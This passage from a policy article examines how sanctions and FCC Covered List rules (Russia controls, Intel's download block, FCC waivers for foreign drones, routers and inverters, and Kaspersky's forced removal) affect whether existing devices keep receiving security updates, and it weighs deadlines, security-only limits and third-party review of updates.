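The United States gave Russia no comparable grace period. On 24 February 2022, the day Russia began its full invasion of Ukraine, the United States started requiring licences to send Russia a wide range of controlled electronics, computers and software, and it refused most applications. The existing exception for bug fixes continued to apply only to civilian customers that were subsidiaries or joint ventures of companies from the United States and partner countries. A German manufacturer's factory near Moscow could still receive a fix for controlled software, but a Russian-owned factory with the same machines could not.

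Many ordinary updates were not on the control lists, so companies had to decide whether to supply them. Intel stopped shipping processors to Russia in March 2022 and suspended its business there in April. Russian users also lost access to its download pages. Downloads of drivers and support tools resumed in January 2023, though sales remained suspended. Intel said this access was part of its warranty obligations.

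A warranty is a reasonable basis for deciding which updates to allow, because the customer has already paid for a working product and the update only keeps it working. The same argument would apply to a processor in a Russian weapons factory, so governments may not accept it. Intel cannot easily tell the two customers apart when they download the same file.

The block was fairly easy to get around. A Russian user could connect through another country, and Linux publishers still offered the microcode files that Intel releases for Linux. The people most likely to miss updates were therefore small businesses and households with no one to look after their computers, rather than the military.

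### Drones and routers in the United States

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must authorise most electronic devices before companies can import or sell them. It refuses new authorisations for anything on its Covered List, a list of equipment that national security officials consider an unacceptable risk. Until late 2025, the list covered equipment from particular companies, such as Huawei. Since then, the FCC has added classes of foreign-made products, whoever makes them.

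In October 2025, shortly before the first of these additions, the FCC had banned changes to listed equipment. The ban covered Class I permissive changes, which manufacturers can normally make without filing anything because they don't worsen the characteristics reported when the device was approved. Many firmware updates are Class I changes, so when the FCC listed all foreign-made drones on 22 December, a rule aimed at a few distrusted companies blocked security patches for drones that Americans already owned.

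The FCC corrected this a month later with *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026), which let existing drones receive updates until at least 1 January 2027. The FCC argued that "particular safety and security features regarding the continued operation" of drones "uniquely" supported a waiver. In March it listed foreign-made consumer routers and issued a second notice with the same title. It gave nearly the same reason for that waiver but omitted the word "uniquely".

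| Devices made abroad | Added to the list | First waiver issued | Original end date | Current end date, at the earliest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drones and their critical components | 22 December 2025 | 21 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2029 |
| Consumer routers | 23 March 2026 | 23 March 2026 | 1 March 2027 | 1 January 2029 |
| Power inverters and advanced robots | 28 July 2026 | 28 July 2026 | 1 January 2029 | 1 January 2029 |

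The FCC called the original cut-off dates "convenient" because they matched the end of exemptions that the Department of War had granted for certain products. The dates had little to do with how long people keep a drone or a router. After the cut-off, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Bans New Foreign-Made Consumer Routers* (2026), an existing router could have received updates only with a Conditional Approval, a government exemption for a particular product. To get one, a manufacturer has to commit to moving production to the United States. If it refused, people who already owned its routers would have stopped receiving updates.

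On 8 May 2026 the FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Extension and Expansion of Waiver* (2026) moved both dates to 2029. CE Pro's *FCC Extends Software Update Cutoff on Foreign-Made Routers Until 2029* (2026) reports that industry groups had pressed for a change. The FCC also expanded the waiver to cover Class II changes, which worsen a reported characteristic and require the manufacturer to submit test results. For example, a repair to a router's radio firmware might slightly reduce its performance.

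The waivers cover any software or firmware update that "mitigates harm" to American consumers, including updates that keep a device working with new operating systems. The terms extend beyond security fixes and would easily cover a correction like Intel's voltage fix. In July the FCC applied the same terms to inverters, which connect solar panels and batteries to the grid, and to mobile robots.

A 2029 date is still early for some of these products, since solar inverters commonly last ten years or more. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) explains that companies may also keep importing and selling models that the FCC approved before the listing. A shop could lawfully sell a foreign router in December 2028, and the router would lose the right to updates a few weeks later if the FCC did nothing.

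### Plans for a permanent rule

The FCC's *Third Report and Order and Third Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), adopted on 22 July, proposes to remove that deadline and permanently allow security patches, updates that maintain existing functions and updates for compatibility. It tentatively concludes that this would reduce harm to consumers without adding risks to national security. In late October, the law firm Wiley's *Covered List Roundup* described the permanent rules as still pending.

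The FCC has not decided whether the permanent exemption should include devices from companies named on the list, such as Huawei. The current waivers apply to product classes, so they do not cover a Huawei telecoms device that the FCC approved years ago. The July order also sets stricter rules for named companies, which must now apply for full certification whenever they change a device. This effectively bans changes to equipment on the list, because the FCC may not certify it.

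DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the drone market, falls under both kinds of listing. It told the FCC that a ban on changes would stop owners from installing safety updates and make American airspace less safe. The FCC replied that waivers could solve the problem and already did for drones, which suggests that the waivers cover DJI's older models. But the new certification rule applies to changes by any named company, and the order doesn't clearly explain how the rule and the waivers interact.

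The rules are also unclear about whether security patches need a waiver. One line in the July text allows software changes that do not affect a device's radio emissions without any filing, even if someone other than the approved manufacturer makes them. Most security patches do not affect radio emissions, so that line, read alone, would permit them without a waiver. But in its notices, the FCC treats such patches as prohibited without one, so a manufacturer would be unwise to rely on that line.

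In the same order, the FCC banned new devices that contain certain chips and other "logic-bearing" parts from named companies. It left out software and firmware components for now because it had too little evidence, according to Dickinson Wright's *The FCC Looks Inside the Box*. The ban on parts took effect on 13 October, and within about a week the FCC had barred two products over components from Huawei's chip subsidiary, *Covered List Roundup* reports. A company could apparently still sell a new router with an American chip and firmware from a named Chinese company, if the router met the other requirements for approval. One would expect the opposite from a government worried mainly about who can change the code.

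### What missing updates have cost

No public study appears to have measured how many devices went unpatched, or how long fixes were delayed, because of the Huawei listing, the restrictions on Russia or the FCC's rules. Drones and routers offer little to measure yet, because the waivers have kept updates legal for nearly the whole period. The FCC asked companies for evidence on costs and benefits but gave no figures of its own for lost updates.

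The best indirect evidence comes from routers that lost support for commercial reasons. In January 2024 the US Justice Department announced that it had removed malware from hundreds of American routers. Volt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese state, had used the routers to disguise attacks on critical infrastructure. Most were old Cisco and Netgear models whose makers had stopped issuing security updates.

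Officials cited Volt Typhoon as one reason for restricting foreign routers, according to Morrison Foerster. But the hackers used routers made by Cisco and Netgear, which are American companies, and needed no help from either. If the FCC had let updates end in 2027, millions of newer routers could have become vulnerable for lack of updates, as the hacked routers had.

Lost updates don't always lead to attacks. Nobody has publicly confirmed a large criminal campaign that used Spectre, which is difficult to exploit and often less useful to attackers than an ordinary software flaw. Spectre may have added little risk for an unpatched home computer. A cloud server was in more danger because it runs programs from customers who have no reason to trust each other. Any estimate of the harm has to consider which flaw went unrepaired and how easily attackers could reach the device.

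Researchers could measure the effect of a real cut-off by comparing router models that lost updates with similar models that kept them. Many routers reveal their model and firmware version to anyone who scans the internet, so researchers could track both groups before and after the cut-off and count how many routers in each were later hacked.

### Updates from a supplier nobody trusts

Allowing updates to continue also preserves the supplier's access to the devices. The infected Keenadu tablets received some of their malware in official updates, and FTDI used an ordinary driver update to disable other companies' chips. If officials believe that a supplier might follow a hostile government's orders, it is strange to let that supplier install new code on millions of devices for another three years.

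According to the FCC, FDD used this argument to support full certification of every change a named company makes to its products. FDD wants to stop such a company from getting a harmless product approved and then tampering with it. Certification could help if somebody examined the new code, but the FCC's approval process was designed mainly to test radio emissions, and a backdoor can be added without changing those.

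The US government has cut off updates on purpose at least once. In June 2024 the Commerce Department banned the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software to Americans, and from updating it after 29 September. Like firmware, antivirus software has deep access to the machine, and it depends on frequent updates from its maker.

Shortly before the deadline, Kaspersky's program removed itself from many American computers and installed another company's antivirus in its place. Kaspersky had arranged this to keep its customers protected, although some complained that they hadn't agreed to it. The switch took a few days and involved no bad intentions, but it supports the government's view of how much power an update channel gives a supplier.

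The ban was tolerable because customers had about a hundred days to choose a different antivirus program and could install it in minutes. The owner of a solar inverter can't switch firmware that way and may have to pay an electrician to replace the whole device.

### Deadlines, security fixes and outside checks

A time-limited waiver works best if owners can replace the device before it expires. In Huawei's case, BIS kept renewing a 90-day licence for customers who had no money for new equipment, which gave them little certainty and gave Huawei fifteen months of continued access. A government that wants the equipment gone would do better to set one realistic deadline and pay for the replacements in advance. The deadline might be a few years away for a cheap router, but could be ten years away for an inverter.

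Limiting a supplier to security updates restrains only companies that intend to obey the rule, because a dishonest supplier would call its malicious update a security fix. Security fixes are also hard to distinguish from enhancements. The Spectre microcode gave processors new controls, which might look like an enhancement, and it made many of them slower. Manufacturers often combine repairs with new features in a single file, and separating them would mean more versions to test. The FCC's phrase about mitigating harm is vague enough to avoid some of these disputes.

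Having a trusted third party check each update is the only one of these compromises that directly addresses a dishonest supplier, though inspectors can miss a well-hidden backdoor. Checking also takes time, which leaves devices exposed because attackers can compare a public patch with the old version to find the flaw. Inspectors could release urgent fixes first and examine them afterwards, but an attacker who controlled the supplier would then mark malicious updates as urgent. Advance checks seem most practical for a small number of products at important sites, such as the inverters at a large solar farm, where engineers can isolate the equipment from the internet while they wait.

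Another company could also take over the repairs. The FCC says its new certification rule doesn't apply when an unlisted manufacturer modifies a listed company's equipment, as long as the listed company doesn't count as the producer of the result. Programmers already maintain OpenWrt, a free operating system that can replace the maker's firmware on many routers. But on devices that accept only firmware signed by the original maker, neither OpenWrt's programmers nor a rival manufacturer can install a fix. A government that planned to cut off a supplier could first require it to unlock existing devices, but this would also make it easier for an attacker with access to a device to install malicious firmware.
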